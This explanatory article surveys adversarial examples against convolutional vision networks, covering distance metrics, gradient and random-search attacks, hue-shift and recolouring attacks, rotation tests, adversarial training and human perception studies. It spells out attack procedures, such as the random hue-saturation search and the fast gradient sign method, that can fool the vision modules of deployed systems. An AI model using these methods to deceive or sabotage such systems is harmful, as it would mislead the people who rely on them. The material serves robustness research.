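# How hue shifts, rotations and single-pixel changes fool convolutional vision networks, and what this means for agents

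## Convolutional networks and the meaning of a small change to an image

A convolutional network is a neural network that slides the same small filters over every position of an image. Engineers use these networks to name the object in a photograph and to read handwriting. In robots and game-playing programs, they can serve as the vision module, which turns camera or screen pixels into the features or labels the program acts on. The best of them match or exceed human accuracy on standard test images. Yet shifting the hue of the whole picture, rotating it modestly, moving it by one pixel or recolouring a single pixel can make the same networks give a wrong answer, even when the change wouldn't affect a person's answer. Researchers call an image altered in this way an adversarial example.

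### From pixels to class probabilities

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of pixels, with three numbers per pixel for the amounts of red, green and blue. An image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Image files usually store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers often rescale them to between 0 and 1.

A filter is a small block of weights, for instance 27 weights covering 3 by 3 pixels in 3 colours. The network lays the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, adds up the products and writes the sum into a new grid, the feature map. Then it moves the filter one pixel along and repeats the calculation with the same weights. A filter with positive weights on its left side and negative weights on its right gives a large sum wherever a bright region has a darker one to its right, so its feature map marks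 these edges. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability.

Each layer has many filters, and each filter produces a feature map. A non-linear step, which commonly replaces every negative value with zero, is applied to these maps before the next layer's filters slide over them. Some layers also subsample, keeping only every second value in each direction or the largest value in each two-by-two block. Subsampling twice shrinks a map of 32 by 32 values to 16 by 16 and then to 8 by 8, and each remaining value depends on a wider patch of the original image.

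The final classifier computes one score per class from what remains. The usual last step, according to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), is a function called softmax, which converts the scores into class probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for ship become 67%, 24% and 9%. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability.

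Three collections of labelled images recur in this research:

- MNIST holds grey-scale pictures of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes.
- CIFAR-10 holds colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as airplane, cat and ship.
- ImageNet holds much larger photographs in 1,000 classes, which researchers often resize to 224 by 224 pixels.

The designers of convolutional networks wanted them to recognise an object wherever it appeared. Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, simulated a forerunner whose last layer responded to a learned pattern regardless of its position, even if its shape or size changed slightly. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, presented convolutional networks as a way to build knowledge about two-dimensional shapes into a network's structure, through local connections and constraints on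 the weights. Their check-reading system processed millions of bank checks a month.

Let x be an image, T a transformation such as a shift to the right, and f a network or one of its layers. The function f is invariant to T if f(T(x)) = f(x), so the output stays the same. It is equivariant if f(T(x)) = T(f(x)), so the output moves with the input. A classifier ought to be invariant to shifts, since a bird on the right of a picture is still a bird. A convolutional layer is equivariant to shifts because it applies the same weights at every position. Subsampling should then discard the exact position. In the university lecture slides *Deep Learning*, Kainz describes the resulting invariance as only approximate, because subsampling in steps of more than one pixel breaks the equivariance it depends on.

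Convolutional networks lack even this partial protection against other transformations. Ghodsi points out in *Deep Learning*, another set of lecture slides, that convolution is not equivariant to rotation or changes of scale. A filter for upright edges does not become a filter for tilted ones when the picture tilts. Sliding a filter doesn't help with colour either, because each filter has separate weights for red, green and blue. A standard network has to learn any tolerance for turned or recoloured objects from its training images.

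### Measuring a small change

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, define an adversarial example as an altered image that is visually similar to the original but that the classifier labels differently. Anyone can check the labels by running the network, but visual similarity has no exact definition. They note that a rigorous definition would need a formal account of human perception.

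Researchers disagree on how similar a changed image must be to the original. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) found no consistent definition of an adversarial example in the literature and adopted a broad one that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake. It then sorted attackers by the limits on what they may do. Some may make only indistinguishable changes, which a person cannot notice, while others may make content-preserving changes, which can be obvious as long as the picture still shows the same thing. Hue shifts and rotations are usually content-preserving, since a person can see that a photograph of a dog is tilted and still recognize the dog.

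Most studies replace similarity with a distance that a computer can calculate, and count an altered image as similar if the distance stays below a chosen limit. Carlini and Wagner describe three such distances:

- The number of pixels changed (written L0). A pixel counts once, whether one of its three colour values changes or all of them.
- The Euclidean length of the change (L2), which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences over all values.
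- The largest single change (L∞), which is the biggest difference in any one value, however many others change too.

These can rank the same alterations very differently. Three changes to a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, illustrate this.

| Change | Pixels changed | Euclidean length | Largest single change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1.73 | 1 |
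| Every value rises or falls by 8/255 | 1,024 | 1.74 | 0.03 |
| Black and white stripes, one pixel wide, move sideways by one pixel | 1,024 | 55.4 | 1 |

In the one-pixel edit, three values change by 1 each, so the length is √3, or about 1.73. In the faint change, all 3,072 values move by 8/255, so the length is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. The lengths are almost equal, but the first change is a conspicuous dot and the second is a haze over the whole picture. The one-pixel shift turns every black value white and every white value black. Its length, √3072, is the greatest possible distance between any two images of this size, although most people would have trouble telling the two pictures apart. Stripes one pixel wide are the extreme case, but with stripes eight pixels wide, a one-pixel shift still has a length of about 19.6, eleven times that of the faint change. Gilmer and colleagues point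 out that moving an image by one pixel is subtle to a person but, for most images, large by any distance in this family.

In a behavioural study, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found that none of these distances matched human perception, and neither did a comparison of the features inside a deep network. Of the 32 papers it surveyed, 27 used pixel distances in their attacks, half of those because earlier papers had. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) nonetheless uses a distance between network features, on the grounds that true perceptual distance is too hard to compute and that this substitute correlates well with human judgments of similarity. Both findings can be true, because a measure can correlate with human judgments without accurately predicting when people start to notice a change.

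Even a fixed limit on the largest change to any pixel value does not determine whether people notice the alteration. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed bird photographs to 330 people and asked which ones had been altered. Participants spotted over 80% of the changes made with a limit of 8/255 and missed almost all of those made with a limit of 1/255. In a smaller user study in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which concerns attacks on models that handle both images and text, participants identified only 27.4% of the altered images at a limit of 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. The two studies used different pictures, attacks and instructions, so the gap between their results can't be attributed to any one of these.

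Some changes within the usual limit are not only noticeable but also lead people to label the image differently. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked people to label CIFAR-10 images that an attack had altered by at most 8/255 per value. They estimate that about 10% no longer fitted their original label; one altered horse no longer looked like a horse to the participants. The study was small, and the images came from attacks on an unusually resistant network, which tend to mislead people more. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) contains a similar but preliminary observation for a different model. Counting such images as the network's errors holds it to a standard that people cannot meet either.

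### First reports and kinds of attack

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) began the search for faint changes in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the change r with the smallest Euclidean length that makes the network label x + r as l while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. An exact solution cannot feasibly be found for a deep network, so they used an approximate optimisation method, which succeeded on every image they tried. For AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, they published altered pictures of various objects, all of which the network labelled "ostrich". The typical change per pixel value was 0.0065, less than two steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

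Random noise of the same size does far less harm. On MNIST, changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, designed to fool a small non-convolutional network, reduced its accuracy to zero, but random noise of size 0.1 caused it no errors. The small network also misclassified 20.3% of the images altered to fool a somewhat larger one. The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* traces the wide interest in the subject to these results.

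Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made the search cheap. Their fast gradient sign method calculates, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and moves every value by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ the network's weights and y the correct label. The method works because small changes add up. If a unit takes a weighted sum of n values and its weights have average size m, the change moves the sum by εmn. This shift grows with n, even though no single value changes by more than ε.

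The two methods also have different aims. Szegedy and colleagues carried out a targeted attack, which succeeds only if the network gives one particular wrong label. An untargeted attack is easier because any wrong label counts as success. The difficulty of a targeted attack also depends on the target, and Carlini and Wagner report separate results for a random wrong class, the easiest and the hardest. Success rates from targeted and untargeted attacks are therefore not directly comparable. Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. Computing the gradient in the formula above requires access to the network's weights, whereas a black-box attack uses only the network's outputs.

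### Three kinds of accuracy

Ordinary accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network labels correctly. To measure accuracy on altered images, a tester must first choose an attack space, the set of changes that the test allows, such as every rotation up to 30 degrees. Random-change accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly when the tester applies one randomly chosen change from that set to each image. Worst-case accuracy is the share that the network labels correctly under every change the tester tries.

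Random-change accuracy and worst-case accuracy can differ greatly. Suppose a tester tries 20 angles, and the network misreads each image at exactly one of them, never the upright one. Ordinary accuracy is then 100%, random-change accuracy averages 95%, and worst-case accuracy is zero. Random-change accuracy is the relevant measure for a camera that tilts by chance, while worst-case accuracy matters when an opponent can choose the tilt, or when a machine sees the same object at many angles and must not make a single mistake.

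Worst-case figures depend on how thoroughly the tester searches. A tester can try all of 20 angles, but a limit of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each of 3,072 values, so the number of combinations can have 3,780 digits. Testers therefore rely on gradient methods, and a weak search makes a network look more robust than it is. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed were less robust than first reported.

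### Adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues also used their method as a remedy. Adversarial training generates altered images during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. Theirs gave equal weight to the loss on the original images and on the altered ones. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.25 per pixel, it cut one network's error on altered images from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network remained highly confident in the errors it still made. Later work usually states the goal as a contest between two optimisations:

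minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ], with no value of δ larger than ε

The inner search looks for the change δ that does the most damage to the current network f, and the outer one adjusts the weights θ to reduce that damage. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a common ten-step inner search takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary step.

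Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In Redgrave and Czajka's tests on CIFAR-10, a standard convolutional network labelled 92% of unaltered images correctly and none under attack at 8/255. After adversarial training, it labelled 74% of unaltered images correctly and 28% under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues reached a worst-case accuracy of 74% in 2024, using far more computation and 300 million synthetic training images. On ImageNet, with the tighter limit of 4/255, a large convolutional network tested in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) scored 78.8% on unaltered images and 60.1% under attack.

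Reznik and colleagues then tested whether such networks divide images into categories as people do. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which led two adversarially trained networks to favour different labels, and had 60 people choose between the two labels. The four networks used to make the pictures each matched people's choices about half the time. That figure means little by itself, because when two networks favour different labels, the person's choice must match one of them. A better test used 17 other adversarially trained networks that played no part in making the pictures. These agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time, so resistance to faint noise had not given these networks human category boundaries.

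### From faint noise to everyday changes

By the late 2010s some researchers doubted that faint noise was the right thing to study. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need their changes to be undetectable, and found no compelling case. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and people who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match can evade automatic detection by visibly cropping the picture, because their viewers do not mind.

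Engstrom and colleagues instead objected that carefully computed noise is unlikely to arise by itself, whereas cameras tilt and objects sit off-centre all the time. They credit Fawzi and Frossard with first observing, in 2015, that small rotations and shifts can fool networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In their own experiments, Engstrom and colleagues found that a few random rotations and shifts are often enough to fool a network, so the weakness is a concern even without an attacker. They also found that adversarial training against faint noise does not reliably protect networks against rotations and shifts.

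Everyday changes are also easier to search. A rotation takes one number to describe, a shift in position takes two, and a hue shift takes one, the angle by which every colour moves around the colour wheel. A tester can therefore try a fine grid of possibilities using only the network's answers.

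## Shifting the hue of a whole image

A hue shift moves every colour in an image by the same angle around the colour wheel. A large shift can turn a red apple green or blue, while a small one can give the whole picture a slightly odd cast. How often a hue shift fools a convolutional network depends on how many shifts the tester may try and on what else changes with the hue.

### Hue, saturation and value

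To shift the hue of a pixel, a program first has to separate it from the rest of the colour. The usual way is to convert the amounts of red, green and blue (RGB) into hue, saturation and value (HSV), each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Value is the largest of the three colour amounts.
- Saturation is the gap between the largest and the smallest amount, divided by the largest. Every grey has saturation 0, and a colour that lacks red, green or blue altogether has saturation 1.
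- Hue is the position on the colour wheel. It starts with red at 0, passes through yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta, and returns to red at 1.

The red pixel (200, 50, 50) has a value of 200/255, or about 0.78, and a saturation of (200 − 50)/200 = 0.75. When a pixel has more red than green or blue, its hue is (G − B) divided by six times the gap between the largest and smallest amounts. This pixel has equal green and blue, so its hue is 0. Shifting the hue a third of the way round the wheel takes it to 1/3, which is green. Value and saturation don't change, so the largest amount is still 200 and the smallest is still 50, and the new pixel is (50, 200, 50).

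A shift of exactly one third of the hue circle changes every pixel in the same way. The red value moves to green, the green value to blue and the blue value to red, so the first layer of a convolutional network receives the colour channels in the wrong order. Grey pixels have no hue, so they don't change.

The red pixel's value stays at 200, but its brightness changes. Programs that convert colour pictures to greyscale commonly compute brightness as 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, because the eye is most sensitive to green and least to blue. This formula gives the red pixel a brightness of about 95 and the green one about 138. Another third of a turn makes the pixel blue, (50, 50, 200), with a brightness of about 67.

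A hue shift can therefore create, remove or reverse edges between light and dark. If the red patch lies next to a grey one, (95, 95, 95), the boundary is almost invisible in greyscale, but after the shift the coloured side is 43 steps brighter. If the red patch lies next to a green one, the green side is brighter at first. After the shift the patches are green and blue, and the originally red side is brighter by 71 steps. When a network misreads a hue-shifted picture, the cause may be the unfamiliar colour or the altered pattern of light and dark, and we can't tell which from the error alone.

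Such a shift is very large by the pixel distances in the previous section. It changes two of the red pixel's three values by 150 steps each, almost nineteen times the usual limit of 8.

### A random search through colours

In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) used hue shifts as an attack. They justified such a visible change with a finding from psychology that people name new objects by shape more than by other features. They expected a good classifier to recognise an object in the wrong colour too.

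Their attack looks for a hue shift δH and a saturation shift δS, the same for all pixels, that solve this problem:

minimise |δS| subject to H* = (H + δH) mod 1, S* = clip(S + δS, 0, 1), V* = V and F(x*) ≠ F(x)

Here F is the network, x the original picture and x* the recoloured one. "Mod 1" means that a hue pushed past 1 starts again from 0, and "clip" cuts off any saturation outside the range from 0 to 1. They search for a solution by trial and error:

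1. Draw a hue shift at random from the whole wheel and add it to every pixel.
2. Draw a saturation shift at random between −i/1000 and i/1000, where i is the number of tries already made, and add it to every pixel.
3. Convert the picture back to RGB and run the network on it.
4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise start again, up to 1,000 tries in all.

On the first try i is zero, so only the hue changes. After a hundred tries the saturation can shift by up to 0.1, and by the end it can shift by almost 1, which is enough to remove nearly all of a picture's colour or make it garish. Starting with small saturation shifts favours natural-looking results. The search uses only the network's labels, so it is a black-box attack.

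Hosseini and Poovendran tested the attack on CIFAR-10 against VGG16, a convolutional network with 16 layers of weights. VGG16 labelled 93.6% of the unaltered test images correctly. After the attack, which had up to 1,000 tries per image, VGG16 labelled 5.7% correctly.

The first try alone, a random hue shift with no change in saturation, fooled VGG16 on just over 14% of images. Its accuracy after that one shift was roughly 80% to 86%, depending on whether the 14% includes images it had already misclassified before the shift. VGG16 classified most images correctly under most hue shifts, but the search found a colouring that fooled it for nearly every image, so its worst-case accuracy was 5.7%.

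Some pictures must also be much less vulnerable than others. If every picture had a 14% chance of being misclassified on each try, fewer than 1% would still be classified correctly after about 31 tries, yet 5.7% were after all 1,000. That 5.7% reflects changes in saturation as well as hue, because the later tries alter both. Hosseini and Poovendran give no worst-case figure for hue alone.

A targeted version of the attack, which aims for a specific wrong label, succeeded in 35.4% of cases. Each CIFAR-10 picture has nine possible wrong labels, so recolouring could push a picture into about three of them on average.

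A network that Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained to resist small pixel changes still fell from 87.3% to 8.4% accuracy under the same search. Hosseini and Poovendran got much better results with data augmentation, training VGG16 on both original and randomly colour-shifted images. It scored 89.9% on unaltered images, 3.7 points lower than without the augmentation, and 69.1% in the worst case. They warned that the network had probably learned to tolerate only this kind of change and would remain vulnerable to others.

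The attack also works on images larger than CIFAR-10's. *ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) repeated it on 3,000 ImageNet photographs. The attack changed the label assigned by ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network, for 88.9% of them. The rate was 93.1% for the smaller ResNet-18 and 99.4% for AlexNet, the oldest of the three.

### Keeping the colours plausible

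A network might misclassify a violet horse because its training pictures showed only brown, grey and white ones. Later attacks therefore limited the new colours, so that unfamiliar colour would be a weaker explanation for a failure.

In the ReColorAdv attack, which Laidlaw and Feizi describe in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019), the attacker chooses one function that maps each colour to another and applies it to every pixel. Pixels that had the same colour before the attack still match after it, which preserves outlines and shading. A hue shift is a special case, but the function may also push reds one way and blues another.

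The attack defines the colour function f on a grid of points in colour space and interpolates between them. To keep the result inconspicuous, no colour may move by more than 6% of the range along any axis, and a penalty discourages neighbouring colours from moving in different directions. The attack uses CIELUV, a colour space that separates lightness from colour and in which the distance between two colours roughly matches the difference that people see. But with too many grid steps along the lightness axis, the attack could still turn the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple.

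Unlike the random search, ReColorAdv uses the network's gradients to find the most harmful function, so the attacker must know the network's weights. On CIFAR-10, its slight recolourings of whole images cut the accuracy of ResNet-32, another convolutional network, from 92.2% to 3.0%.

Removing colour from images before classification did not stop the attack in Laidlaw and Feizi's test. A network that worked in greyscale scored 88.3% on unaltered images and 4.1% under attack. The function f can change lightness as well as colour, and changes in lightness remain in the greyscale image. An ordinary hue shift would also alter the greyscale image somewhat, as the change in the red pixel's grey value from 95 to 138 shows.

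Adversarial training gave partial protection. Under the ReColorAdv attack, a network trained on ReColorAdv images kept 45.8% accuracy. A network trained only on faint noise, with the usual limit of 8/255, kept 50.6%, and one trained on noise by a different method, TRADES, kept 59.2%. Hosseini and Poovendran found a much lower figure, 8.4%, for a noise-resistant network, probably because their hue shifts changed the colours more. ReColorAdv changes each colour slightly, which is fairly close to what noise training covers, while an unrestricted hue shift can turn red into green.

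Shamsabadi and colleagues based a different attack, ColorFool, on the idea that people notice odd colours more on some things, such as faces, than on others, such as walls. A separate network first divides the picture into regions such as person, sky or curtain. ColorFool then leaves people unchanged, keeps vegetation between green and yellow, keeps sky and water between green and blue, and recolours everything else at random. It works in Lab, a colour space similar to CIELUV, and leaves lightness alone, so it preserves the pattern of light and dark much better than a hue shift does. The changes start small and grow with each try.

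On ImageNet, ColorFool changed ResNet-50's label on 91.7% of images. It did so with lightness held fixed, which is good evidence that unfamiliar colours can mislead a network even when the brightness pattern stays nearly intact. But its images were less likely than those from the older Hosseini and Poovendran attack to fool a network the attacker had not queried. Of the images made to fool ResNet-50, 59.2% of ColorFool's also fooled AlexNet, compared with 76.9% of the older attack's. Shamsabadi and colleagues attribute this to the older attack's larger colour changes, which affect the whole image.

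Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, replaced such hand-made rules with colours taken from real photographs. From a large collection of labelled scenes they gathered 20 typical colour distributions for each of 150 kinds of region. For a given picture, the attack picks a distribution for each region, blends them in proportion to the regions' areas and computes a single linear map that gives the whole picture the blended colours:

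x′ = T(x − μ) + μ′

Here μ is the picture's average colour, μ′ is the average of the target colours, and T is a 3×3 matrix that stretches and rotates the colours around the average. The attack samples 50 such targets, keeps the one that does the most harm to a network the attacker can inspect, then adjusts T slightly to increase the harm. It repeats this ten times and keeps the most harmful result.

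Yuan and colleagues recoloured pictures to fool ResNet-18, then tested them on other networks. ResNet-50 misread 66.7% of the recoloured pictures, compared with 7.5% of the originals. For VGG-19, a relative of VGG16, the error rate rose from 11.4% to 72.1%. They also tested three vision transformers, networks that cut a picture into patches and relate every patch to every other one. The transformers' error rates rose too, from 13.3% to 53.0% for ViT-S and from 5.8% to 32.8% for DeiT-S. Recolouring can therefore fool transformers as well as convolutional networks, although most of the evidence comes from convolutional networks.

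### What people see in a recoloured picture

All these attacks rest on the assumption that people would still see the same thing. A critic can object that the picture may look so obviously doctored that nobody would trust it, or that the new colour may change the right answer. A lemon turned green can pass for a lime, and then a network that no longer labels it "lemon" has made no mistake.

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested the first of these with 346 participants. Each person passed a colour-blindness test, then rated 50 real ImageNet photographs and 50 altered ones on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Extra pictures were included to catch people who weren't paying attention. An attack would pass if its pictures scored within 0.2 points of the real ones.

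None of the six attacks in the study passed, and the colour attacks scored badly. Pictures from the Hosseini and Poovendran attack averaged −1.06, against 0.92 for the real photographs shown alongside them. Pictures from Natural Color Fool averaged −1.69, the lowest of the six, against 1.03 for their accompanying photographs, even though the attack borrows natural colours.

This weakens earlier researchers' evidence that such pictures look natural. Shamsabadi and colleagues, like Yuan and colleagues, relied on NIMA, a network that predicts how highly people would rate a picture's quality. For attacks on ResNet-50, NIMA gave ColorFool's ImageNet pictures an average score of 5.24 and the originals 5.23. Fazlija and colleagues did not test ColorFool or NIMA, but they compared several other automatic measures with their participants' ratings. Together, those measures ranked Natural Color Fool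 first of the six attacks, while participants ranked it last.

The ratings may be harsher than the attacks generally deserve. Fazlija and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against faint noise, and suggest that fooling it may take more conspicuous changes. Hosseini and Poovendran's attack succeeded on only 14.2% of their pictures, while Natural Color Fool succeeded on 92.2%. The Hosseini and Poovendran attack widens its saturation shifts after every failed try, so its colours tend to be stranger when a network is hard to fool. Participants saw only the pictures that had fooled the network.

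The 14.2% is also hard to reconcile with the 88.9% that Shamsabadi and colleagues measured for an ordinary ResNet-50, and with the collapse of the noise-resistant network on CIFAR-10. The choice of photographs may explain part of the gap. Fazlija and colleagues kept only photographs that showed a single ImageNet object and that the network had classified correctly with high confidence. The network's confidence has to fall further before it misclassifies such photographs, so the figure is weak evidence of how it would do on ordinary ones.

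The study leaves the second objection open, because it tested whether pictures looked modified, not whether people could recognise what they showed. Someone can be certain that a photograph of a purple dog has been altered and still see that it shows a dog. Hosseini and Poovendran judged by eye that the objects in their pictures remained recognisable. This is easy to accept for CIFAR-10, whose classes, such as airplanes, frogs and trucks, come in many colours or have distinctive shapes. It is harder to accept for ImageNet, where colour helps define some classes, such as lemons, oranges and many bird species. People would probably also hesitate over some of the images that ImageNet networks got wrong, but none of these studies measured how many.

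### Recent measurements

The attacks above search for the worst colouring of each picture. Three more recent studies measured how well models do when the colours are changed without such a search.

Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, rotated the hue of the ImageNet test images in steps of 36 degrees and measured the accuracy of ResNet-34, a convolutional network, at each of the ten angles. Every image got the same ten rotations, so the result is an average over fixed changes rather than a search for the worst one. An ordinarily trained ResNet-34 scored 73.9% on unaltered images and averaged 61.8% over the ten angles, with sharp drops at some of them. That average includes the unaltered images, at zero degrees. Without them it is about 60.5%, a loss of about 13 points, which is close to the share of CIFAR-10 images on which one random hue shift fooled a network in 2018.

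In greyscale the same network scored 62.4%. Taking colour away entirely thus did slightly less damage than supplying the wrong colours.

Kihara and colleagues then tried to reduce this dependence with the help of event cameras. The pixels of an event camera register only changes in brightness, so its recordings consist mainly of moving edges and contain no colour. The researchers took a ResNet-34 that had learned to classify such recordings of ImageNet pictures and used it as a teacher for a second ResNet-34, which saw the normal colour pictures. This technique, called distillation, trains the student to match the teacher's class probabilities as well as the correct labels:

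loss = (1 − α) · L_label + α · T² · L_teacher

L_label is the ordinary loss, and L_teacher is high when the student's probabilities differ from the teacher's. The weight on the teacher, α, is 0.2. The temperature T, which is 3, flattens both sets of probabilities so that the student also learns which wrong classes the teacher assigns higher probabilities.

They compared the student with networks trained in other ways, all of them ResNet-34. The figures are percentages of test pictures classified correctly.

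| Training | Unaltered | Average over ten hue angles | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9 | 61.8 | 62.4 |
| Distilled from event-camera recordings | 69.7 | 65.4 | 64.6 |
| Distilled from edge drawings of the photographs | 71.2 | 66.1 | 65.1 |
| With random noise added | 74.4 | 62.6 | 63.3 |
| Adversarial training against faint noise | 66.0 | 50.6 | 49.5 |

The event-camera student lost only about 5 points when the hue changed, compared with 13 for the ordinary network, though it started 4 points lower. The event camera was not essential, because a student whose teacher had seen only black-and-white edge drawings, computed from the ordinary photographs, did at least as well on both colour tests. Like the event-camera teacher, this teacher had never seen colour.

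The event-camera student's advantage also shrank when the ordinary network was trained for longer and with stronger data augmentation. The ordinary network then averaged 64.0% over the nine non-zero angles, compared with 65.8% for the student, which reduced the student's lead from about 4.4 points to 1.8. The student now trailed by 5 points on unaltered pictures, so it would be a poor choice for a system that mostly processes images with normal colours.

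The adversarially trained network lost more accuracy under hue shifts than any other network Kihara and colleagues tested. They suggest that training against faint noise discourages a network from using fine texture and may make it rely more on colour. Training a network to prefer shape over texture didn't make it more tolerant of hue shifts either. That network averaged 62.3%, about the same as the ordinary network.

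Models that answer questions about pictures also make mistakes when colours change. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 32 vision-language models, which combine an image encoder with a language model, in *COLORBENCH*. They started with 493 pictures, each with a multiple-choice question whose answer did not depend on colour. They shifted the hue of the whole picture, the object the question asked about or the largest unrelated region by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. This gave nine altered versions of each picture, and people removed examples that looked unnatural or hardly differed from the original.

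A model earned credit for a picture only if it answered correctly on the original and on every altered version. The score is therefore worst-case accuracy over a short, fixed list of changes, without a search for the most harmful hue. InternVL2.5-78B, an open model, scored highest at 86.2%. Google's Gemini 2 Flash scored 70.7% and OpenAI's GPT-4o 46.2%; newer models have since replaced both. A model that got the original picture wrong also received no credit, so these scores reflect both sensitivity to colour and inability to answer the question.

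GPT-4o's score rose to 69.9% when Liang and colleagues prompted it to reason step by step. The prompt did not change the image encoder, so many of the failures must have come from how the model used the encoder's output. The results also don't bear directly on convolutional networks, because the InternVL models use a vision transformer to encode images, and OpenAI and Google have not published the design of their encoders.

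In *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a version of CLIP that uses a convolutional network, ResNet-50, to process images. CLIP learned to match images with text from captioned pictures. It classifies a picture by choosing the class name that matches it best, with no further training on the classes. It correctly classified 81.0% of ordinary photographs of 37 kinds of fruit and vegetables. Gare and colleagues then searched the web for the same foods in nine colours, using phrases such as "purple lemon", and removed irrelevant results by hand. On these pictures, accuracy fell to 51.3%.

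CLIP often mistook an object for something that usually has the colour shown. Its prediction for a yellow eggplant, for example, shifted towards "lemon". Describing each class by visual attributes chosen from sample images raised accuracy on the oddly coloured images to 55.1%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs rose by a similar amount, so the gap remained at about 30 points.

Colour probably doesn't account for the whole 30-point fall that Gare and colleagues attribute to it, because by their own description the pictures include sketches and drawings as well as naturally rare varieties and artificially coloured fruit. A drawing of a blue lemon differs from a photograph of a yellow one in more than hue. The test also didn't search for the worst case or use hue-shifted copies of the original photographs, so it is weaker evidence about hue shifts than the ResNet-34 measurements. But yellow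 eggplants do grow in gardens, and a vision module that sorts vegetables could receive a picture of one that no attacker has altered.

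## Rotating an image, alone and together with a shift

A rotation turns an image around its centre, and a shift moves it sideways or vertically. Unlike a large hue shift, a modest rotation doesn't change an object's colours, so odd colours can't explain the resulting errors. But rotation also cuts off the image's corners, leaves empty areas in their place and blurs fine detail, so a fair test has to separate these side effects from the effect of the rotation itself.

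### Where the pixels go

Let u and v be a pixel's horizontal and vertical distance from the centre of the image. A rotation by the angle θ, followed by a shift of δu and δv pixels, moves that pixel to a new position:

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

A pixel 10 places to the right of the centre has u = 10 and v = 0. Rotating it by 30 degrees and then shifting it 3 pixels to the right moves it to u′ = 8.66 + 3 = 11.66 and v′ = 5. Pixels have whole-number positions, so no pixel of the new image lies exactly there.

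Programs solve this by interpolation. For each pixel of the new image, they calculate which point of the old image it came from and blend the four pixels around that point. Bilinear interpolation gives nearer pixels more weight. For the point (4.3, 7.8), the pixel at (4, 8) gets a weight of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the other three get 0.24, 0.14 and 0.06. When the point falls midway between four pixels, each gets a weight of 0.25, so a fine pattern of black and white dots turns grey. Quarter turns of a square image need no interpolation, because every pixel lands exactly on a pixel position.

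Rotating an image barely moves its centre but moves its edges a lot. In a 32 by 32 pixel image, a 30-degree rotation moves a corner pixel about 11 pixels, out of the frame. Even a modest rotation is therefore a very large change when measured by the pixel distances that most attacks use.

### The smallest transformation that changes the label

Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, asked how far one has to move, turn or resize an image before a classifier changes its answer. For an image I and a classifier f, their invariance score is

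Δ(I; f) = min d(e, τ) / ‖I‖, subject to f(I_τ) ≠ f(I)

Here τ is a transformation, I_τ is the transformed image, e is the transformation that does nothing, d is a distance between transformations and ‖I‖ is the Euclidean length of the image. A high score means that only a large transformation changes the label.

The distance d is hard to define because degrees and pixels have no common unit. The Euclidean distance between the two images doesn't solve this. If a white bar on a black background moves just far enough to clear its old position, that distance is the same as if the bar had moved across the picture and turned as well. Fawzi and Frossard instead linked the two images by a path of tiny transformations, added up the Euclidean length of each change, and used the length of the shortest such path as the distance. Their algorithm tries the transformations nearest to the original image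 first and stops when the label changes. It moves in steps of half a pixel, 9 degrees or a tenth of the image's size.

On MNIST, a small convolutional network scored 1.5 for combined shifts, rotations and changes of size. Two classifiers without convolution scored lower, a linear classifier at 0.6 and a support vector machine at 1.1. Adding transformed copies of the training images raised the support vector machine's score by about 50%, above that of the convolutional network trained without such copies, so training data could make up for a less suitable design.

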